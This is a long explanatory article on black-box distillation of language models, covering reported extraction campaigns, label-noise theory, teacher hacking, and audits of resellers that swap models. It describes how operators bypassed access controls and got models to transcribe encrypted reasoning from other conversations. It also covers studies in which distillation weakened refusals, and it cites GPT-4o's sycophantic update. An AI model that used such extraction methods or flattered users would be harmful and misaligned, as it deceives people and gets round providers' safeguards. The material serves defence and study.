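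Using the teacher as a judge requires fresh queries throughout training, so the grading standard changes if the provider changes the model partway through. A discriminator can work from a fixed set of the teacher's answers, but it rewards only resemblance to them, so it pushes the student to imitate the teacher even where the teacher is wrong or carries a backdoor.

Ye and colleagues report that a student model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights) came close to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation of chat answers. Earlier work on imitation gives some reason to be cautious about that kind of test.

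### Style and ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reports that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident, well-organised style without its factual knowledge. Many developers were training such models at the time and reporting that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters found the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's and had trouble noticing the missing knowledge. On targeted tests, however, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT unless the imitation data covered the task heavily.

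DeepSeek's R1 distilled models, released in January 2025, seemed to show that a student model can gain reasoning ability from another model's text. DeepSeek trained six open Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its reasoning model R1 and including reasoning traces. It used no reinforcement learning on the students. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning solved 47.0 per cent.

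The two findings are fairly consistent. DeepSeek's data covered mathematics and programming heavily, and Gudibande and colleagues also saw gains on tasks that their data covered heavily. DeepSeek's traces also showed how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself, and the base models were much better than those of 2023. A difference that matters particularly here is that DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. It had ways to check the answers, and a trainer without any would have kept the wrong ones too.

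A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Song and Zheng describe experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which improving the teacher made the student better at first and then worse, with the student's size and amount of training held fixed. Those experiments used ordinary web text and the teacher's full output probabilities, so the result may not carry over exactly to students trained on a teacher's answers. Still, a student's poor performance is weak evidence that its teacher was bad.

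### The reported campaigns

The accusation that companies use this method on competitors' models became prominent in January 2025, about a week after R1's release. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI claims DeepSeek copied ChatGPT's homework* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft said they had evidence that large amounts of data had been taken from ChatGPT the previous autumn, and that they suspected DeepSeek had trained on it. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, claimed "substantial evidence" but presented none. Just Security reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions.

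Anthropic published figures the same month. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
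| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by autonomous agents, tool use |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1 per cent. DeepSeek's count is the smallest, but it still equals nearly a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used for its own distilled models. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the exchanges were used for training.

Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, account metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. The metadata pointed to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check these records. The records also show only what someone asked and received, so Anthropic is inferring that the answers became training data. This inference is fairly good for MiniMax, because Anthropic detected the campaign before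 MiniMax released the model it was training, the timing fitted the company's public plans, and almost half the traffic switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

In some prompts, Claude was asked to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result looks like a reasoning trace, but Claude wrote it after the answer. A student trained on it learns plausible reasoning for the answer, which may differ from the reasoning the teacher used.

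Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign involving 28.8 million exchanges. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly bought access through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". The agencies also advised US companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation.

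### The advisory's dates

Part of the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and the general-purpose model V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Of the twelve, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini", which isn't the exact name of any OpenAI model, were available before those releases of V3 and R1.

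The mistake may only be an end date that is too early, since DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025 and the agencies may have meant those. But the advisory also uses the distillation to explain why DeepSeek's published training cost of 5.6 million dollars is misleading. That figure comes from V3's original technical report, so only distillation done before the end of 2024 could have affected it, and nine or ten of the twelve models didn't exist by then. The section on DeepSeek doesn't give the number of exchanges, which might have resolved the question.

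The list for Moonshot is also odd because it includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model whose outputs can be obtained without a proxy or false account. These oddities make the advisory poor evidence about which teacher contributed to which student. They don't show that the campaigns didn't happen, since Anthropic's account rests on separate records.

China's government rejected the accusations the next day. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson called them baseless, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of double standards because US developers have distilled Chinese models, according to the statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to "self-reliance", according to Broadband Breakfast's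 *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Four of the companies had not responded to the Associated Press when that report appeared, and Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Much of the Commerce Ministry's case is about whether distillation is wrong, so it doesn't settle how much took place.

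### Getting at the hidden reasoning

Some campaigns have tried to recover the reasoning traces that companies withhold. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an operation that began in early July and peaked on July 24 and 25 with 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that related prompts came from a cluster of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether all the operators belonged to one group.

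OpenAI's servers send the customer the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software returns it with the next request so that the model can continue from it. The operators exploited this by moving an encrypted block into a different conversation and asking the model there to write it out in plain text. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, independent researchers had found a related weakness in the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which transcribed it. Their attack stopped working after they reported it.

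OpenAI has since tied each block of reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and older models can no longer read blocks from GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. At the rates for earlier requests, 16,000 attempts would yield about 8,640 traces before the change and 32 after it. OpenAI ran these tests on its own defences, and a determined attacker may find a method the tests didn't include.

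### Whether abilities arrive without safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI share the Frontier Model Forum's concern that a student could gain the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. This can happen only if the student learns something the teacher's safeguards restrict, the safeguards don't transfer, and the student's trainer doesn't add adequate replacements. Anthropic says the safeguards are "unlikely" to transfer but gives no measurement.

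OpenAI has studied whether restricted abilities transfer to a student, because it is concerned that training on harmless programming work may teach skills that also help an attacker. It started each run from the same pretrained model and trained it on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. The training data for one version of the student contained what a customer would see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's tool use. The data for the other contained the exact reasoning traces.

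OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* gives a qualitative account of the outcome. After the first round of training, the student with exact traces usually did better. After further reinforcement learning, it led only when both students could use the largest amount of computing tested, and it fell behind when they had less. OpenAI concludes that protecting traces can limit the transfer of cyber abilities. The result supports at most a modest version of that conclusion, because the advantage depended on the computing budget. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, they found that approximate traces from current interfaces improved reasoning as much as the full hidden traces.

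OpenAI's comparison measures what exact traces add to ordinary outputs. Measuring how much cyber ability the ordinary outputs pass on would require a third student, trained on neither the traces nor the outputs. The comparison also does not show whether either student would refuse a harmful request.

Classifiers that screen requests and staff who close accounts are outside the teacher model, so a student can't acquire these safeguards from the teacher's text. A student could learn the teacher's tendency to refuse, because refusals are text, and several groups have measured this.

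*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment with 50 harmful medical prompts. The teacher was Meditron-7B, a medical model, and the student was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its answers. An automated judge rated the student's answers unsafe on 43 of the prompts, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for the Llama model before training. Training therefore made the Llama model much less cautious. But a teacher that fails on two-thirds of harmful prompts has few refusals to pass on, so the experiment is weak evidence of how students of a well-guarded model would behave.

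A strong teacher doesn't guarantee a safe student. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), the teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, against which only 3.1 per cent of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) succeeded. The training was meant to make students more resistant to jailbreaks, but it made them less safe. The paper suggests that distillation magnifies a teacher's small weaknesses. A simpler possible cause, which the paper also cites, is that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is entirely harmless and selected by humans.

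*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. The experiments used automated judges and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so the size of the effect could differ in other setups. If ordinary training has a similar effect, this loss of safety is a general risk of retraining, and the teacher's text may be only one way to cause it.

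A student can learn to refuse when its training data include refusals. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training on data from another model, Qwen3-8B, improved the safety of one of the R1 distilled models by 25.3 per cent but made its reasoning worse. *SafeSteer* (2026) used on-policy distillation with a teacher steered to refuse. The teacher turned down nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but the student became safer without copying this excessive refusal, so a student doesn't necessarily take on all of its teacher's behaviour.

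Trainers can also add safeguards after distillation. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter R1 distilled model with two versions that other researchers had retrained for safety. Both retrained versions handled every direct harmful request safely, but they were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful aim from fragments. They also refused 41.2 and 36.4 per cent of harmless prompts, against 1.6 per cent for the original. This trade-off isn't inevitable, as *DART* (2026) shows. Its student model learned the teacher's reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe. After a further stage of auditing and repair, the student was more accurate and less toxic than the model the researchers had started from.

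The companies' claim therefore holds best for a trainer who collects only useful answers and does nothing more. Such a trainer could easily miss the change, because a trusted check set of medical or programming questions measures whether the student's answers are correct. A student can score higher on it while becoming more willing to help with harmful requests. To detect this, the trainer needs to test the student on a separate set of harmful and harmless requests before and after training.

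## When the teacher is wrong

A teacher that nobody has altered to affect its students still gives some wrong answers. The harm depends partly on how many errors there are, but mostly on whether they follow a pattern.

### Random and systematic error

Take a two-class task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that the correct label for review $x$ is "positive", which can be anything from 0 to 1 because some reviews are ambiguous. The best possible classifier answers "positive" whenever $\eta(x)$ is above one half. Now suppose the teacher flips the correct label with probability $\rho$, whatever the review says. The student then sees "positive" with probability

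$$\tilde\eta(x) = (1-\rho)\,\eta(x) + \rho\,(1-\eta(x))$$

and subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\tilde\eta(x) - \tfrac12 = (1-2\rho)\big(\eta(x) - \tfrac12\big)$$

If $\rho$ is below one half, the factor $1-2\rho$ is positive, so $\tilde\eta(x)$ and $\eta(x)$ are on the same side of one half. The best classifier for the flipped labels is therefore also the best one for the correct labels. *Label Noise* (2024) calls this property immunity, because a learner can ignore such noise and still learn the right classifier.

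Random flips slow learning. With $\rho = 0.3$, a kind of review that is positive 90 per cent of the time is labelled "positive" only 66 per cent of the time, so its margin over one half falls from 40 percentage points to 16. The number of labels needed to detect a margin is roughly inversely proportional to its square, so the student needs about six times as many.

With more than two classes, the distribution of the wrong labels matters. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, distinguishes symmetric noise, which spreads errors evenly over the other classes, from asymmetric noise, which favours particular ones. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, the correct label remains the most common until the error rate reaches 90 per cent. If all the errors go to one wrong class, the limit is again 50 per cent.

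Training on more of the teacher's labels does not correct its systematic errors. Suppose the teacher labels every sarcastic review positive, and 5 per cent of all reviews are sarcastic and negative. For those reviews, $\tilde\eta(x)$ is 1 although $\eta(x)$ is close to 0. The student that best fits the teacher's labels also labels them positive, so it is wrong on that 5 per cent.

The derivation also works if $\rho$ varies from one input to another, as long as it stays below one half everywhere. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion for students flexible enough to represent the best classifier. But wherever the flip rate exceeds one half, the wrong label is more likely than the correct one. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, proved that in the worst case the student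 is left with an error proportional to the average noise rate. Improving on this requires some correct labels or strong assumptions about the data.

Random label flips don't describe a model's mistakes well. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that when a model supplies the labels, no separate process corrupts them. If the teacher always gives the same answer to the same input, its flip rate on that input is either 0 or 1. A student can still sometimes improve on such a teacher because it generalises across similar inputs, and a mistake that is fixed for one review may look like a random flip among similar reviews.

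### How far the student's error can be from the teacher's

A trainer can measure fidelity without any correct answers, and it limits how far the student's error can be from the teacher's. Let $E_T$ and $E_S$ be the error rates of teacher and student, and $D$ their rate of disagreement. Split $D$ into $a$, the share of inputs where they disagree and the teacher is wrong, and $b$, the share where they disagree and the teacher is right. With two classes, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer must be giving the right one, so

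$$E_S = E_T - a + b, \qquad D = a + b$$

If every disagreement falls on a correct answer, then $a = 0$ and $E_S = E_T + D$, which is the highest possible value. If every disagreement falls on a mistake, then $b = 0$ and $E_S = E_T - D$. When $D$ is larger than $E_T$, that isn't possible, because the student can't correct more mistakes than the teacher makes. At least $D - E_T$ of the disagreements then fall on correct answers and become errors of the student's own. Together these give

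$$|E_T - D| \;\le\; E_S \;\le\; E_T + D$$

For a teacher with 10 per cent error and a student that disagrees with it 5 per cent of the time, the student's error is between 5 and 15 per cent. In 1,000 inputs, the teacher makes 100 mistakes and the student disagrees 50 times:

| Where the 50 disagreements fall | Student's mistakes |
|---|---|
| All on the teacher's mistakes | 50 |
| Half on mistakes, half on correct answers | 100 |
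| At random | 140 |
| All on correct answers | 150 |

The student beats the teacher only if more than half of their disagreements fall on the teacher's mistakes. This is hard to achieve when the teacher is mostly right. For example, if the teacher gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the student rejects 50, it breaks even by rejecting 25 of the 100 wrong answers and 25 of the 900 correct ones. To do that, it must be nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one.

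Disagreement also limits the student's error under other measures. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses an earlier inequality in which the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit, plus $\epsilon$, where the misfit is the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. In the two-class count, $D$ is the misfit and $\epsilon$ is exactly $2b$. Disagreement therefore helps the student as long as little of it is on examples the teacher labeled correctly.

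### How a student can exceed its teacher

Students outperformed their teachers before today's language models existed. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) trained a teacher on ImageNet's labels, used it to label a much larger set of photographs, and trained a student of at least the same size on both sets. The student had to reproduce the labels the teacher gave to clean images, but from distorted copies and with parts of its own network randomly switched off.

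In one comparison with 130 million extra images, a teacher with 84.0 per cent accuracy produced a student with 85.1 per cent. The student reached only 84.3 per cent when it trained on the extra images without distorting them or switching off parts of the network. A student that exactly matched the teacher's soft labels would have nothing more to learn from them, and the distortions and switching-off prevent this. They also make the student more consistent across versions of an image, as in FixMatch. But the student also trained on ImageNet's correct labels, so the result doesn't show what someone with only a teacher's answers could achieve.

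In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) took large pretrained models from the GPT-4 family and trained them further on the answers of much smaller models, without correct labels. They also trained each large model on correct labels, then calculated how much of the gap between the teacher's score and the score with correct labels the student had closed. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the model trained on correct labels 90, the student has closed half of the gap.

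In "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (Burns et al., 2023), GPT-4 was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher. On 22 language tasks, it typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The successes probably came about because the large models had already learned much of what they needed in pretraining, and the teacher's labels mainly showed them which task to do. In ordinary black-box distillation, the student is usually the weaker model, so it has less knowledge of its own to correct the teacher's errors.

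Burns and colleagues also found signs that students copied the teacher's errors. The students' rate of agreement with the teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment takes correct labels. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's label, raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 with the weakest teacher and strongest student.

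### Which mistakes a student can correct

Lang and colleagues' condition for this kind of correction is that the student must be unable to fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. In their example, a crude teacher labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label.

A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly, including every mistake, by giving weight only to those two words. A student that works from a representation of the review's meaning has more trouble copying it. Suppose the rule mislabels a negative review because it contains "incredible". Paraphrases of that review may contain "horrible", and the rule labels those correctly. A student that gives a review and its paraphrases the same label can't copy the mistake without also mislabelling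 those paraphrases.

When Lang and colleagues trained a student of the second kind, it did better than the rule on only one of the two classes. Of the negative reviews that the rule had labelled, the rule got 11 per cent wrong and the student 4 per cent, in the worst of five runs. Of the positive ones, the rule got 33 per cent wrong and the student 35 per cent. Their measure of how well mistakes connect to correctly labelled neighbours was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones. The same student can therefore correct one group of mistakes and keep another, which an overall accuracy figure can hide.

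The condition explains why sarcastic reviews are a problem. If the teacher mislabels all of them, each one's closest neighbours have the same wrong label. The student can then learn to label sarcastic reviews positive without doing worse on other reviews.

In a later theoretical paper, *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a simple convolutional network learning from an even simpler one. With abundant data, the student corrected the teacher's labels early in training, but training for too long could undo the gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too much on a weak teacher's labels.

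Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can beat a teacher of the same size and type even when the student is trained until it fits every answer. Their models are linear, with $p$ adjustable weights, and the student sees $m$ of the teacher's answers. If $m$ is smaller than $p$, many settings of the weights fit all the answers, and training picks the smallest. This confines the student to $m$ of the $p$ possible directions, so it can't reproduce the teacher completely. The student beats the teacher if the part of the teacher it fails to reproduce contains more noise than truth.

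The student learns too little from a few answers, but it picks up the teacher's noise if it gets too many. The useful range depends on how noisy the teacher is and how the data vary, and in some cases there are two separate useful ranges. In a second model, where the student is larger than the teacher, more answers always help under certain conditions. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that Busbridge and colleagues found a similar limit when distilling real language models, where adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. So buying more answers from an imperfect teacher may make the student copy its mistakes more exactly.

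### Teacher hacking

A student can also get worse by training for too long on the same answers. This is hard to study in language models because nobody has the true distribution of, say, good summaries to compare with. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, got around this by letting one model define the truth. They called it the oracle. The experiment went as follows:

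1. The oracle answered real prompts, and a teacher trained on its answers.
2. The teacher answered prompts, and a smaller student learned from it by logit distillation.
3. During training, the researchers measured the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle.

In practice, a trainer can at best measure the student's distance from the teacher. Teacher hacking occurs when that distance keeps falling while the student's distance from the truth rises. The name comes from reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores from an imperfect reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

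The main test used summarisation, with models from the older T5 family and a fixed set of 200,000 summaries. The student trained on the full set up to about 50 times. At first it moved closer to both the teacher and the oracle, but later it kept approaching the teacher while moving away from the oracle. The same happened in translation and instruction following.

When either the teacher or the student wrote new answers for every batch, the student kept moving closer to both. Training for only one to three passes over the fixed set also avoided the problem. This requires fewer answers, since writing a new answer to each of 200,000 prompts on each of 50 passes would take 10 million.

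Mixing in text written by the student also worked well. When this text made up 10 per cent of the training data, the distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and when it made up half, teacher hacking disappeared. However, this method requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, which a black-box trainer usually can't get.

Such a trainer can still vary the prompts. When Tiapkin and colleagues kept the number of summaries the same but used fewer prompts with several answers each, teacher hacking got worse. The training loss and the distance from the teacher hardly changed, so the measures a trainer would normally watch did not reveal the damage. In translation, the variety of prompts made almost no difference. Collecting two or three answers per prompt instead of one helped when the set of prompts was fixed.

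A possible warning sign of teacher hacking is a change in how the student's distance from the teacher falls during training. On a log-log plot, the distance fell in a straight line when the student trained on new teacher answers, but with a fixed set of answers it departed from that line when teacher hacking began. A trainer who sees only the teacher's text can measure the student's loss on new teacher answers, but this loss equals the distance plus an unknown constant, which makes the straight line harder to recognise.

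The models tested were small, and many trainers make only a few passes over their data, so teacher hacking may be uncommon in practice. New answers from the teacher prevent only the extra damage from repetition, and the student still learns the teacher's systematic errors.

### What filters remove and what they leave

Trainers often try to discard wrong answers before training. A confidence threshold keeps only answers whose probability, according to the teacher, is above a set value. Xie and colleagues used a low threshold, 0.3, mainly to remove photographs that fitted none of the classes. For text, the probabilities are often unavailable, but a trainer can ask the same question several times and keep the answer only if the teacher repeats it. A majority vote instead keeps every question and takes the most frequent answer.

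A made-up example shows what these filters do. A teacher answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On 800 easy ones it is right 95 per cent of the time. On 120 hard ones it is right 60 per cent of the time. On the other 80 it has a misconception and is right only 5 per cent of the time. The table gives the expected results, rounded, with five independent samples per question for the two filters:

| Questions | Wrong with one sample | Wrong after majority vote | Kept if all five agree | Wrong among those kept |
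|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy | 40 | 1 | 619 | 0 |
| 120 hard | 48 | 38 | 11 | 1 |
| 80 with a misconception | 76 | 80 | 62 | 62 |
| All 1,000 | 164 | 119 | 692 | 63 |

Majority voting almost eliminates mistakes on easy questions and removes some on hard ones. With 25 samples instead of five, the number of mistakes on hard questions would fall to about 18. But on questions where the teacher has a misconception, voting makes the labels slightly worse, because it removes the few correct answers the teacher gave by chance.

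Requiring all five answers to agree reduces the error rate from 16.4 to 9.1 per cent, but nearly all the remaining errors come from the misconception. The filter removes scattered errors, which the student might have corrected by itself, but not the repeated errors it will probably learn. It also drops most of the hard questions, so the student gets less practice on them. Someone introducing errors deliberately could get them past the filter by choosing confident, consistent ones. Voting among different teachers helps only if most of them don't share the misconception.

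Checking final answers by program can catch even a confident mistake, because the check doesn't depend on what the teacher usually says. DeepSeek could discard wrong answers to its reasoning problems this way. The check still misses bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer. A teacher might simplify 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, which gives the correct answer, 1/4. The trace passes, and a student that learns the method will simplify 12/24 to 1/4 instead of 1/2. Lucky guesses also pass. If a teacher guesses on 200 questions with four options each, about 50 answers will be correct, and the student will train on whatever reasoning came with them.

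Programs that check answers can be incomplete as well. Suppose a teacher writes code that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. Tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 all pass, but the code is wrong for 2100. If the teacher also wrote the tests, they may well contain the same mistake. For many tasks, such as summarising a report or giving medical advice, no program can decide whether an answer is right.

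For those tasks, the trainer needs a trusted check set. In the example, a set that included enough of the 80 questions would make the misconception obvious, because the teacher gets 19 out of 20 of them wrong.

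## When the teacher may not be the model it is said to be

The model behind a name can change between days or even between requests, and earlier results on the trusted check set then no longer apply.

### How the name and the model come apart

A reseller can charge for an expensive model and forward some or all requests to a cheaper one. Distillation campaigns often buy access through resellers, so many black-box trainers face this risk.

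A company that hosts a model may also compress it by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits and so saves memory and usually time. The loss in accuracy can be tiny. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3-70B scored 78.17 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and an 8-bit version scored 77.84. Quantisation this mild would probably harm a student much less than a swap to a smaller model.

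Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same, because the operator can put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before every request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the version of the chatbot Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

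Developers also update models without renaming them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version, still called GPT-4o, flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. Anyone who collected ChatGPT's answers that week had two teachers under one name. A check set of factual questions could easily have missed the difference, since a flattering answer can still be correct.

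Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) every hour for more than four months. They found 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at the hosting company Fireworks and 0.8 at another, Chutes. Some of these may have been changes to the hardware or software while the model stayed the same.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A trainer can test identity by comparing the endpoint with a reference that is known to run the right model:

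1. Send the same prompts, with the same settings, to both.
2. Calculate how far apart the two sets of answers are.
3. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate, to see how large the distance gets by chance.
4. Reject equality if the real distance is larger than, say, 95 per cent of the shuffled ones.

Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared several distances and got the best results with the maximum mean discrepancy,

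$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}\,k(y,y') + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y')$$

where $P$ is the reference, $Q$ is the endpoint and $k(y,y')$ counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The distance is large when answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources.

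Suppose we prompt the reference model and the endpoint to name a colour in one word. The reference model returns "blue" 80 per cent of the time and "red" 20 per cent, while the endpoint returns each half the time. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.68, two from the endpoint match with probability 0.5, and an answer from one matches an answer from the other with probability 0.5. The distance is $0.68 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.18$.

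In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantised or watermarked versions of a model in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. One company's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its sample answers looked like those of a model with less random output. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that the host has swapped the model.

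Mixing makes substitution much harder to detect. If a share $\lambda$ of the endpoint's answers comes from a substitute $S$, then $Q = (1-\lambda)P + \lambda S$, and substituting this into the formula gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \lambda^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,S)$$

If a fifth of the answers are substituted, the distance is one twenty-fifth of what it would be if all of them were. In the colour example it falls from 0.18 to 0.0072, and the trainer needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it. Cai and colleagues saw the same effect in practice. When 20 per cent of the answers came from an 8-bit version of a large Llama model, the test rejected equality about as often as it would for an endpoint that served only the stated model.

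Simpler checks did worse. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its quantised version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name doesn't help much either, because a one-line system prompt can change the answer.

### What audits of resellers have found

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers, which they call shadow APIs. They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers. In late 2025, they tested eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends prompts to an endpoint and finds the known model whose responses are most similar. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the model the service claimed to sell.

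Six of those 11 matched a weaker model. For instance, GPT-5 from two of the services matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The other five matched a larger or newer model, or another version of the same one, which cutting costs would not easily explain. The GPT-5 matches are also doubtful. Accuracy on a mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5's, a much smaller drop than a 9-billion-parameter model should cause. Either the matches were wrong or the services sent only some requests to the small model.

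Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on endpoints they set up themselves, and it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of cases where the endpoint served the claimed model. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one in 24 such endpoints, so chance is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches. However, the real services may have been harder to classify than the test endpoints.

A correct match didn't guarantee good answers. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they scored about 37 per cent on medical examination questions, compared with 83.82 per cent for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money. A trainer with a medical check set would have noticed the low scores at once, without testing the model's identity.

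*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of more recent models, compared 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with the official services. It flagged seven of the ten that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. A low price may therefore be a weak warning sign, but the sample is small ($p = 0.07$), and Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy. Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 pairs of reseller and model, and seven gained or lost a flag.

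Five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. Either a long hidden system prompt or false accounting could explain the surplus, and customers can't tell which it was.

### Closed models need the provider's own answers

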